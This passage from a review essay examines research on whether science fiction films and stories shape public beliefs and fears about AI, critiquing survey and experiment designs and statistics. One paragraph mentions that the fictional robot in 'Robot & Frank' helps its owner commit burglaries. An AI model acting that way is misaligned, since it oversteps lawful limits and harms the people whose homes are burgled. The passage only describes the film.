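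### A worked example: realistic films and a robot takeover

Nader and colleagues tested more directly whether people get their beliefs about AI from film and television. Their paper also shows how a small difference can come to be treated as evidence that viewing influences those beliefs.

Of the 1,222 respondents, 560 said they got information about AI from entertainment and 572 said they got it from the news, with many naming both. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a robot takeover, though they should have been if films teach people to expect one. They were more likely to say that AI could replace human jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

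The researchers then divided people by whether they thought entertainment media represent AI realistically. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of how many people in each group held each of five beliefs about AI.

| Belief | Find screen AI realistic | Do not find it realistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) | 1.3 |
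| AI could replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) | 0.6 |
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) | 2.8 |

The last two rows have smaller totals because they leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

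Among people who find screen AI realistic, 108 think AI could take over the world and 347 do not, so the odds are 108 to 347, or about 0.31. In the other group, the odds are 33 to 142, or about 0.23. The odds ratio is 0.31 divided by 0.23, or about 1.3.

Nader and colleagues describe these odds ratios as how many "times more likely" one group is to hold a belief, which makes some differences sound bigger than they are. They write that people who find screen AI realistic are 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic, but the percentages are 83% and 64%, a ratio of only 1.3. Similarly, the odds ratio of 4.0 for emotional relationships corresponds to 42% against 15%, or just under three times as many. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages only when few people hold the belief.

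The two groups differ by five percentage points in belief in a world takeover, which could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, 141 of 630 people, or 22.4%, believed in a takeover. If realism made no difference, we would expect about 102 believers in the larger group and 39 in the smaller one. The actual numbers were 108 and 33, each only about six away from the expected number. A chi-square test, which measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones, gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this big roughly one time in five. The data are compatible with odds ratios from about 0.9, a slight difference in the opposite direction, to about 2.1.

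The paper prints a p-value of 0.005 for this row, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers tested three groups instead of two. They sorted answers into agree, neither and disagree, and the printed table leaves out 592 of the 1,222 respondents, who presumably answered "neither". In the whole survey, 228 people said that AI could take over the world, so 87 of these 592 (15%) must have said so. Testing all three groups together gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is much closer to the printed figure but still does not match it.

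The surveillance row makes this explanation less likely. The paper reports a p-value of 0.003 for that row, which is close to the value of about 0.002 from a test of the two printed groups. A test of all three groups gives less than 0.00001, so a three-group test does not explain the paper's p-values in general.

Other parts of the paper also suggest a possible error. Its abstract gives the threshold for significance as "p < 0.5", presumably meaning 0.05. According to the methods section, the researchers did not run chi-square tests on questions where people could tick several answers, yet the takeover, jobs and surveillance rows all come from such a question. The researchers have put the survey data in a public archive, so someone could rerun the test to check.

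Belief in a takeover was lowest, at 15%, among people with no opinion on whether screen AI is realistic. They were also the least likely to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, perhaps because they had thought less about AI and ticked fewer boxes of every kind. If the three-group calculation is right that they are the people missing from the comparison, the difference would reflect interest in the subject more than the influence of films.

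The other four differences in the table are large enough to take seriously, but together they do not indicate fear. People who found screen AI realistic were more optimistic about AI and less likely to say it could replace jobs or run surveillance. Nader and colleagues suggest that these people learn about AI from fiction, which tends to feature love stories and apocalypses, while job losses and surveillance are covered in the news. This explanation fits the result on relationships well, but it also depends on the result on a takeover, which is weak.

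The influence could also run the other way, with views formed outside film shaping how realistic people find screen AI, because the researchers asked about realism and not about how much screen AI people watched. Someone who already expects AI to take over the world has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Someone whose employer uses cameras to time toilet breaks may select surveillance as a concern but call screen AI unrealistic, because films about robot lovers don't address that concern.

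People who call screen AI realistic in answer to a single question may also be thinking of very different machines, most of which do not kill anyone. When the same respondents rated titles separately, 57% thought *Black Mirror* realistic and 54% said so of *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Only 35% said this of the *Terminator* films, and 49% called them unrealistic.

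### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict arises because the teams measured different things. Liang and Lee measured fear, Brewer and colleagues measured support, and Nader and colleagues mainly asked what AI could do. A fan might be a little more nervous than average about intelligent machines, support paying for research on them, and believe that they will never take over the world. That fan's answers would count as evidence for all three papers.

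Asking how often people watch science fiction is also a crude measure of what they have seen. Someone who watches *Star Trek* every evening gives the same answer as someone who watches *Terminator* films every evening. If hopeful stories make viewers more favourable to AI and frightening ones make them less so, the average effect could be close to zero even though both kinds of story influence viewers. In Young and Carpenter's research on autonomous weapons, people who watched frightening franchises were more opposed to the weapons than people who watched hopeful ones.

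The surveys are also poorly suited to detecting an influence that almost everyone shares. If four in five people have seen a well-known AI film, and many of the rest have heard of Skynet, then people who rarely watch science fiction are not an unexposed comparison group. A survey comparing heavy and light viewers would find no difference if popular culture had raised everyone's fear of AI by the same modest amount. This is a particular problem for testing cultivation theory.

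The panel also covered only six months. An adult who had watched such films since childhood could have acquired a fear of AI decades before the first interview in March 2020, and the panel would record that fear as part of the person's starting attitude. The panel shows that frequent viewers did not, on average, become noticeably more or less supportive than others during the middle of 2020, but it does not show how their attitudes first formed. Nearly two-fifths of the original respondents did not take part in the second round.

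All these surveys are old by the standards of AI. Liang and Lee's data come from 2015 and the other two American surveys took place in 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pintér reviews research published up to 2025 but describes no survey of the general public with data from after that release. In 2020, many people had little experience of AI that they could recognise as AI, and fiction had less competition as a source of ideas about it. Films may have less influence now that people can try AI for themselves, or more influence if a chatbot that discusses its own feelings makes HAL seem less far-fetched.

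In the Delaware survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who did not. The gap between people who often watched science fiction and people who did not watch it was also 12 percentage points. Experience with AI may increase support for it, but people who already liked AI may also have been more likely to use voice assistants, just as they may have been more likely to watch science fiction.

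### Asking people whether films influenced them

In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked people directly whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI. They ran the survey in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Of the 121 respondents, 113 said that science fiction had influenced their views at least slightly, including 16 who said that it had done so extremely.

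The respondents were far from typical. The researchers recruited them from internet forums, including some for science fiction fans, and then from their own personal and professional networks. About a third had doctorates, and 59% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. The question also did not ask whether science fiction had influenced them positively or negatively. Someone who became a programmer because of R2-D2 would count as influenced, and so would someone who fears AI because of Skynet.

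For *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India in March 2025. Of these students, 67.5% agreed that science fiction films had affected their views of AI. More than four in five were aged between 18 and 25, and two-thirds were studying computer sciences. Less than a quarter of eligible students took part, and those with something to say about films may have been the most likely to reply.

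There are reasons to be cautious about these answers. Twenty-one students said they never watched science fiction films, but only eight respondents disagreed that such films had influenced them, so at least 13 students who never watched the films agreed or gave a neutral answer. The abstract describes respondents as deeply concerned about loss of control, yet their average concern about AI surpassing human control was 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average concern about unethical use was higher, at 3.57. The scale was also confusing because it placed "concerned" below "neutral".

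The survey asked about Indian as well as American films. About 48% of the students watched Hollywood science fiction at least three times a year, compared with 25% for Bollywood. The sample is too small and too uniform to show whether people who grew up watching different robots now have different fears, since all the students came from one university and most watched both kinds of film.

Even in a much larger sample, such answers would be weak evidence, because people often cannot tell where their opinions came from.

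### Two reviews with different conclusions

Duan and colleagues reviewed research published between 2011 and 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals in science fiction "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". They narrowed 1,650 search results to eight or nine studies (both numbers appear in the article), very few of which could support that conclusion.

The list includes a course that used science fiction to teach ethics, Cave and Dihal's article on the four hopes and fears, and an analysis of 292 news articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. None of these measured whether people who watched frightening films became more afraid. The review nevertheless cites the teaching study and the news analysis as evidence that young people are especially susceptible to negative portrayals, although an analysis of news articles cannot show how young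 readers reacted to them.

Duan and colleagues also seem to have counted Liang and Lee's survey twice. Their table lists a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics as the source of a US population survey in which 26% of people reported heightened fear. Pintér gives the same figure for Liang and Lee, and the article's supposed research question uses the same name for the fear, "FARAI". Liang and Lee also appear under their own names, with the correlation of 0.06.

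The review is also selective about Nader and colleagues' findings. It reports that people who got their information from entertainment were more likely to believe that AI could take jobs and carry out surveillance, but omits that the same was true of people who got their information from the news, and that entertainment had no link with belief in an AI takeover.

In a review of the research, Pintér concludes more cautiously that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the public depends heavily on context. Pintér points out that theoretical writing tends to treat science fiction as a source of distortion and fear, whereas research with audiences finds that people often use it critically or ironically. Pintér also notes that little of the research could establish cause and effect, and calls for more experiments and for studies that follow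 people over a long period.

This summary fits the surveys better, though "complex" may overstate some of the effects. In the national samples, the average difference between heavier and lighter viewers is close to zero once researchers adjust for other differences, and its direction depends on whether they ask about fear or support. The complicated patterns that Brewer and colleagues found with news and conversation came from one panel in one unusual year, so they are best treated as hypotheses until someone finds them again in a new sample.

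## What experiments with films, images and stories show

Surveys cannot easily separate the effects of films from differences between the people who watch them and those who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem, and researchers have used it to test the effects of a phrase, a few pictures, news articles, a short story and a full-length film about a friendly robot. Nobody appears to have used it to test a film or story about a machine that turns against people.

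### Asking Americans about "killer robots"

In 2013 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who were studying opposition to autonomous weapons, had the polling company YouGov survey a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. They also gave everyone a list of hit films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about films when asked about weapons.

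They report in Good Authority that neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect. Carpenter describes a similar result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Support for a ban was much the same whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to watch the films. Among the heaviest viewers, opposition was stronger in those who were asked about the films before the weapons. The order was random, so this comparison is closer to a real experiment. It fits the theory of priming, but it suggests only that the question changed these viewers' answers that day, not that years of watching had made them oppose the weapons. The two groups of heavy viewers may also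 not be quite alike, because half the sample listed their films after answering questions about armed robots, which may have helped them remember more films about armed robots.

### How small an effect the survey could have missed

A result that is not significant does not show that the effect is zero. How much it rules out depends mainly on the number of people. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. With two groups of 500, the standard error of the difference between their averages, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone, is

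√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063 standard deviations.

By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.12 standard deviations. But if the true effect were exactly 0.12, chance would push the observed gap below that line about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.063 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

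If the film question had changed average opposition by more than about 0.18 standard deviations, Young and Carpenter would probably have detected the change. They would have missed an effect of exactly that size one time in five, and the weighting pollsters use to make samples representative usually raises that threshold a little.

On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, 0.18 standard deviations is about nine percentage points. If the film question had raised opposition from 50% to 54%, a survey of this size would have failed to detect the change about three times in four. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect from reminding people of the *Terminator* films, but it does not rule out a shift of a few points, which could matter in a close political contest.

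The same arithmetic shows how the film question could affect enthusiasts without detectably changing the average. If a tenth of the sample were heavy viewers and the question moved them by half a standard deviation, the average for the whole sample would move by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to detect. But each half of the sample would include only about 50 heavy viewers, and with groups that small, an effect must be about 0.56 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Smaller effects reach significance in such groups mainly when chance exaggerates them. The result for enthusiasts is plausible, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with many more of them.

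### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, put images of film villains in front of people. They ran their experiment on 1,936 US adults in March 2020, in the national survey that also provided the first round of Brewer's panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Chance then decided which of four texts each person read with it:

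- a hopeful sentence, which said that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (504 people)
- a fearful sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (490 people)
- both sentences (473 people)
- neither sentence (469 people)

The experiment also assigned pictures at random. One group saw an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, another saw two real personal robots, and a third saw no picture. The remaining 548 people saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous robot from an *Avengers* film. The outcome was support for AI, measured on the same scale from 0 to 4 that Brewer and colleagues used in the panel.

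The pictures had no significant effect on their own. With 548 people seeing the villains and 461 seeing no picture, the researchers again had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as about 0.18 standard deviations. The sentences had slightly more effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the fearful one. Bingaman and colleagues report this gap as 0.17 standard deviations, although their printed averages imply about 0.20. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no sentence, whose average was 2.50.

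The effect of the pictures depended on the text beside them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the fearful sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This gap of almost half a point is the largest among 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if nothing in the experiment had any effect, chance would put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two extremes are the pairs that most people would have predicted. Still, the interaction between text and pictures accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

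The experiment showed a still picture beside a sentence, which is too little to support the claim in Pintér's review that science fiction films could fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI. Some participants may not have recognised the Skynet logo, and those who did may have remembered the Terminator that protects a boy in the second film. The definition may also have narrowed the differences, because everyone, including people who saw no villain, was told that AI sometimes means computers "being able to think for themselves".

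The experiment suggests that a picture of a film villain such as the Terminator may add little to a news article about hospital software but may strengthen the effect of one that already predicts disaster.

### People who read a story or watched a film

In the first experiment of its kind, people found a robot less disturbing if they had read a science fiction story before meeting it. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a pale android with a humanlike face and stumps for limbs. First, some read a short story, some read a leaflet of facts and some read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. Mara and Appel think a story helps people make sense of something that would otherwise be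 strange.

This result contradicts the idea that science fiction always makes people more afraid of robots, but it doesn't show that a frightening story would have been harmless. People can also find a robot eerie without thinking it dangerous, or find HAL's voice soothing and still not want HAL to run a power station. With only about 25 people in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a significant result could easily overstate the true effect.

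In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full science fiction films from 2012, *Robot & Frank* or *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory gets a robot carer and teaches it to help him burgle houses. The robot goes along with this because planning burglaries is good for Frank's mind, which makes it another, milder example of a machine that follows its instructions too far. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he has built a time machine, and it has no robots.

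After nine exclusions, 29 students had seen *Robot & Frank* and 27 had seen the other film. The *Robot & Frank* group reported a much clearer idea of robots that care for old people than the other group did. The difference was 1.00 point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 standard deviations, and it was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. But the *Robot & Frank* group was not significantly more willing to use such a robot. That difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 points two weeks later, with a margin of error of about half a point.

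The effect may be large simply because the students remembered the film. One of the statements that measured clarity was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot look after an elderly man.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude from an indirect path that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of the technology. The film gave students a clearer idea of a robot carer, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots suited their principles better, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random, so students who already liked technology may have found the idea clearer and been more willing to use a robot, without the clarity causing the willingness. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also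 put people off, which would help explain why the overall effect was close to zero.

The experiment also did not support the theory of transportation. Students found the two films almost equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed did not respond differently to the robot film. With so few students, this is weak evidence against the theory. Appel and colleagues accept that a film showing a technology as the dangerous product of human arrogance might have had more negative results, but they did not test one.

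Science fiction may also have less influence than other fiction because people know that it is far from real life. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and colleagues (2014), who put the same kinds of information into ordinary and fantastic stories. Readers used information from both to answer questions about the real world, but used information from the fantastic stories less often. If the same applies to beliefs about danger, a film about a murderous robot in a present-day factory might affect viewers more than one set on a spaceship in 2200.

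### Film studies with no comparison group

Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini came closer to testing the effect of frightening films, but their study design cannot establish it. According to Pintér, they questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about human-robot interaction. Of these students, 77.3% believed that mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030. About half expected life alongside superintelligent machines to make people more anxious, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic.

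Pintér points out that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand. Half of them may already have believed in a takeover. Even a measured change could have come from the article, or from students guessing what the researchers expected, because no group saw different films for comparison. The films also had little in common, so a combined result could hide opposite effects. *Ra.One* is about a video game villain that escapes into the real world, while *Android Kunjappan* is about an old man who grows fond of his robot carer.

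*Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (Dorfling, 2020) surveyed viewers about *I, Robot* (2004) and *Chappie* (2015), which is about a childlike police robot. The films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterwards, but the effect was short-lived and made little difference to their fears and expectations. Dorfling found that viewers used the films to picture ideas about AI that they had got from elsewhere. This fits the view that fiction shapes how people picture AI without causing their fear of it. However, the study relied on a questionnaire and had no randomly assigned comparison group that watched a different film.

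### Frightening articles about real AI

More recent experiments have tested how people react to descriptions of AI presented as fact. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people in the United States answered questions before and after reading several pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of either chatbots or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers chose at random whether the wording was humanlike. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

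The humanlike wording made little or no difference to the 13 outcomes the researchers compared, which included whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace workers. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This suggests that people do not become more afraid of a machine just because someone describes it as if it had a mind. However, the machines in the texts did not have desires or grievances, and a sentence about how a model "thinks" is very different from a story in which Skynet decides that people are a threat.

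A separate group of 97 people read three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which said that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about people losing control of AI, the theme closest to fiction.

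For these results, Hou and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after reading. They did not compare those answers with the answers of people who read neutral articles, so some of the change could come from answering twice. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, and harder questions could have made people sound less confident. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing because it came from a single question and the evidence for it was extremely strong.

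The people who read the doomsday articles also used more humanlike language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, which is lower than one of 2.89 that they call weak. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and 2.67 is a small advantage.

Another experiment produced larger changes with shorter articles. In May 2024, researchers assigned about 3,000 US adults to read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits, a similar one about its risks, or only a definition. The articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read about benefits rated their support for developing AI 0.24 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who read about risks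 rated it 0.67 points lower. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

The gap between the two articles was 0.91 points, or about 15% of the scale. The gap between Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful and fearful sentences was less than 5% of their scale. Several concrete arguments about schools and hospitals therefore seem to have had a larger effect than one sentence about the end of humanity.

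The comparison between the two articles is more reliable than the comparisons with the definition. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the article groups ended up with 829 and 877 readers, compared with 1,330 people who had only the definition. If impatient people have different opinions about AI, removing them from only the article groups would distort the comparisons with the definition group. The researchers also report the same two figures, 0.24 and 0.67, for a different question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

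Articles about AI do not always change how readers feel or think about it. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, had students at a US university read an article that was hopeful, fearful, both or neither. The article that combined hope and fear produced stronger positive emotions, but the articles had no other discernible effect on the students' emotions, perceptions or opinions. When asked to write about AI in their own words, students still mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment.

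Experts' views are probably even harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future and an ordinary news report that did not mention extinction. The experts rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" before and after reading. None of the texts had a clear effect on their views. However, only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, little more than 20 per text, so the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

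### Stories about one person

Researchers tested stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons on 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each story had a version about one victim and a version with statistics. People became more concerned about AI after reading any of the stories, and their concern rose more when the story was about one victim.

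Everyone read about some kind of harm, so the general rise may have occurred partly because people noticed what the researchers were interested in. This is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two versions, because both described the same danger. Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference.

The most compelling story, and the only one the researchers had not based on a news report, was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This suggests that an invented harm can worry people as much as a real one, at least when the story is realistic. But in this story someone else chooses to use the nerve agent, and the AI does not rebel or escape anyone's control. The experiment therefore supports the idea that stories can increase concern about AI, but not the idea that stories about rogue machines do.

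In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used stories about the participants themselves. Their AI system asked people about their lives, began a story in which something went wrong for them, and suggested phrases as they continued it. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the stories were about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, they were about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

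Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Writing also increased policy support more than reading did, but this effect varied much more between the two topics, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

Subtracting the published differences gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's stories alone, which is closer to what happens when someone reads ordinary fiction. Compared with unrelated writing, the stories made the risks feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, but they changed policy views by only about −0.06 and 0.13, respectively.

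Immersion in the story also mattered less than how relevant it seemed to the participant's own life. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimate that the personal stories worked mostly through this sense of relevance, but they did not vary it at random and so cannot be sure. If they are right, a gripping film set on a spaceship may still do little to change its audience's opinions. None of this concerned fear of AI, and opinions about an unfamiliar subject such as satellite security may be much easier to influence than opinions about one that people hear about every day.

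### The experiment that is missing

The experiments also differ greatly in the size of effect they could have detected. The table shows the earlier calculation for six comparisons, treating each as a simple difference between two averages.

| Experiment | What it compared | People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | Film questions first or last | About 500 and 500 | 0.18 standard deviations |
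| Bingaman and colleagues | Film villains or no picture | 548 and 461 | 0.18 |
| Hou and colleagues | Humanlike or plain wording | 366 and 352 | 0.21 |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, satellites | Writing a personal story or reading an expert's | 298 and 303 | 0.23 |
| Appel and colleagues | A film with a robot or without one | 29 and 27 | 0.75 |
| Mara and Appel | A story or a leaflet | About 25 and 25 | 0.79 |

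The two experiments that gave people a work of science fiction were by far the smallest, and both used stories meant to make robots seem less strange. The large experiments on film villains used only a list of titles or a few pictures. A frightening film could therefore have a moderate effect, say 0.3 standard deviations, that none of these experiments had a good chance of detecting.

Researchers would need almost 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations. They could randomly assign people to watch a film about a rogue machine, a film about a friendly one or a film with no machines, and ask them about AI before the film, just after it and several months later. Without the third film, researchers could not tell whether a difference between the first two groups arose because one film had frightened people or because the other had reassured them.

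Famous films are a poor choice for these experiments because so many adults have seen them. An experiment with *The Terminator* would largely measure the effect of seeing it again. Appel and colleagues deliberately chose little-known films, and still had to exclude six students who had seen or heard of one of them. But if Skynet is influential, that is partly because everyone else has heard of it too, and experiments with little-known films can't measure that effect.

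### Years of viewing, and machines at work

Even this experiment would not test cultivation, which predicts that any one film does very little. Suppose each frightening film permanently increased a viewer's fear by 0.02 standard deviations. Fifty films would add a full standard deviation, a very large change, but researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the effect of one film. If each film's effect instead faded within a week, fifty films spread over twenty years would have almost no lasting effect. A one-afternoon experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

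Most of the researchers measured opinions only in the same session. Appel and colleagues followed up after two weeks, and the effect that lasted was on the students' idea of what a robot carer does, not on fear. The students' willingness to use a robot had not clearly changed even at first. Outside a laboratory, people also discuss films, forget them and see news that contradicts them, any of which could strengthen or erase an effect.

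The experiments provide even less evidence about the industrial machines common in this fiction. Participants saw a military network, a comic-book villain and a domestic robot, but no automated factory or mining computer. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) had participants read about the actions of either an AI chatbot or a human assistant at work, then judge AIs or assistants in general. Its subtitle, "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One", suggests how one story about a badly behaved machine could affect the reputation of others. But the setting was the same for both kinds of assistant, so the experiment could not show whether the workplace made any difference.

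Researchers could test whether closeness matters as much as Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest by giving people the same plot in different places. In one version a computer locks the operators out of a mine's control room, and in another it locks a family out of their house. If closeness matters that much, miners should find the first version more worrying than office workers do, but a sample with few miners would not show this difference.

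## How people use science fiction in conversation and when they meet real robots

In most surveys and experiments, people choose from answers that researchers have written. In a group discussion they use their own words and argue with one another, so researchers can see when someone brings up a film, what point they use it to support and how the others respond.

### What people did with Frankenstein

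*Science fiction fears* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), the most detailed study of this kind, was about other technologies. It describes 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales, followed by more than 40 phone interviews. Half the groups began with genetically modified (GM) crops and half with stem cell research and cloning. Most then went on to the other topics, including nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). These groups mostly brought up fiction themselves, whereas the Texas focus groups in Nader and colleagues' study watched film clips.

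People in the groups named more than 40 books and films. "Frankenstein" came up unprompted in about half the groups, usually as a quick way of saying that scientists are arrogant or tampering with nature. Some people used it to make fun of the fear. One woman said "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her picture monster carrots chasing people down the street.

Hughes and Kitzinger's findings suggest that science fiction in general does not make people afraid of technology. People associated nanotechnology most with fiction, and many knew it mainly from *Star Trek* or *Red Dwarf*, but it worried them least. They worried most about GM crops, yet could hardly name a story about GM crops when asked, and people in three groups resorted to "Jack and the Beanstalk". They objected to multinational seed companies, to not knowing what was in their food and to a government that had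 not consulted them.

Three technologies are too few to settle the matter. The fiction about nanotechnology that people took seriously was also mostly friendly, with tiny machines repairing bodies, so we can learn little from the comparison about how frightening stories affect people.

People treated hopeful and frightening fiction differently. They laughed at swarms of murderous nanobots but cited *Star Trek*'s flip phones as proof that fiction comes true. One teenager described *I, Robot* as a film about "robots taking over", but she liked the car that parks itself, and others in her group agreed. When people argued that a grim story might come true, they cited real events such as the thalidomide scandal, the atomic bomb and the invasion of Iraq. Only one group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. They connected fictional machines that identify people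 on sight with the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Science fiction as an alibi

In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Kitzinger (2010) draws on interviews with scientists and policymakers, official documents and press reports to argue that people who blame science fiction for public resistance often do so without strong evidence. The accusation gives them an alibi, because an official who can say that GM protesters have seen too many films does not have to answer their questions about who owns the seeds. Blaming fiction also implies that only scientists see the future accurately.

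Much of Kitzinger's argument would hold even if fiction did influence people, since a worry that began with *2001* can still be justified. But the argument does not show that fiction has no influence, because officials may be right about a claim even if it is convenient for them and they have little evidence for it.

Dismissing a fear as science fiction works differently for AI, because the experts disagree with one another. Some researchers who build AI warn about losing control of it. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls that idea "science fiction", he dismisses them along with the public.

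### Telling shorthand from influence

Someone who says that AI will end "like *Terminator*" may be naming a fear they already had or repeating one they got from the film. Researchers can't tell which from the remark alone.

One sign that a belief came from fiction is that it contains details only fiction is likely to have supplied. One of Hughes and Kitzinger's groups had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved plant stems. Its members thought a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. Clones behave this way in films, but Dolly the sheep, the only real clone they had heard of, was born as a lamb.

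Someone who was using the film only as shorthand for a worry should, on learning that the film is wrong, keep the worry and choose another example. This group asked the facilitator to explain stem cell research, concluded that fiction had misled them, and said that until scientists educated people like them, "all these cloning films" would do it instead.

None of the other 19 groups was this confused. The researchers had chosen the groups for variety, and even in a random sample, one in 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. A study like this can show that fiction sometimes misleads people, and how, but not how often. The 133 participants' opinions were not independent either, because once somebody has laughed about monster carrots, the next speaker may not want to admit to being afraid of them.

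Most participants said that frightening fiction did not affect them, though they thought it might affect children or less mature viewers. Hughes and Kitzinger advise caution about such statements, because people are partly presenting themselves as sophisticated. They point out that people who say they never believe the newspapers often go on to cite a news story as evidence.

### Whether the finding carries over to AI

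*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study from Budapest, reports interviews with 60 students from outside science and technology courses, 30 before ChatGPT appeared and 30 in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used it as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a negative future. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

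Fifty out of 60 is a far higher proportion than in Cave and colleagues' British survey, where 14 of 622 people mentioned fiction when describing AI to a friend. The different tasks probably explain much of the gap. Asking people to describe a terrible future 50 or 100 years away is almost asking them for a film plot, and the interviews lasted at least half an hour.

The students described wars against robots and machine dictatorships, but generally thought that anything so extreme was unlikely and at least a century away. Most thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six entirely unrealistic. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI.

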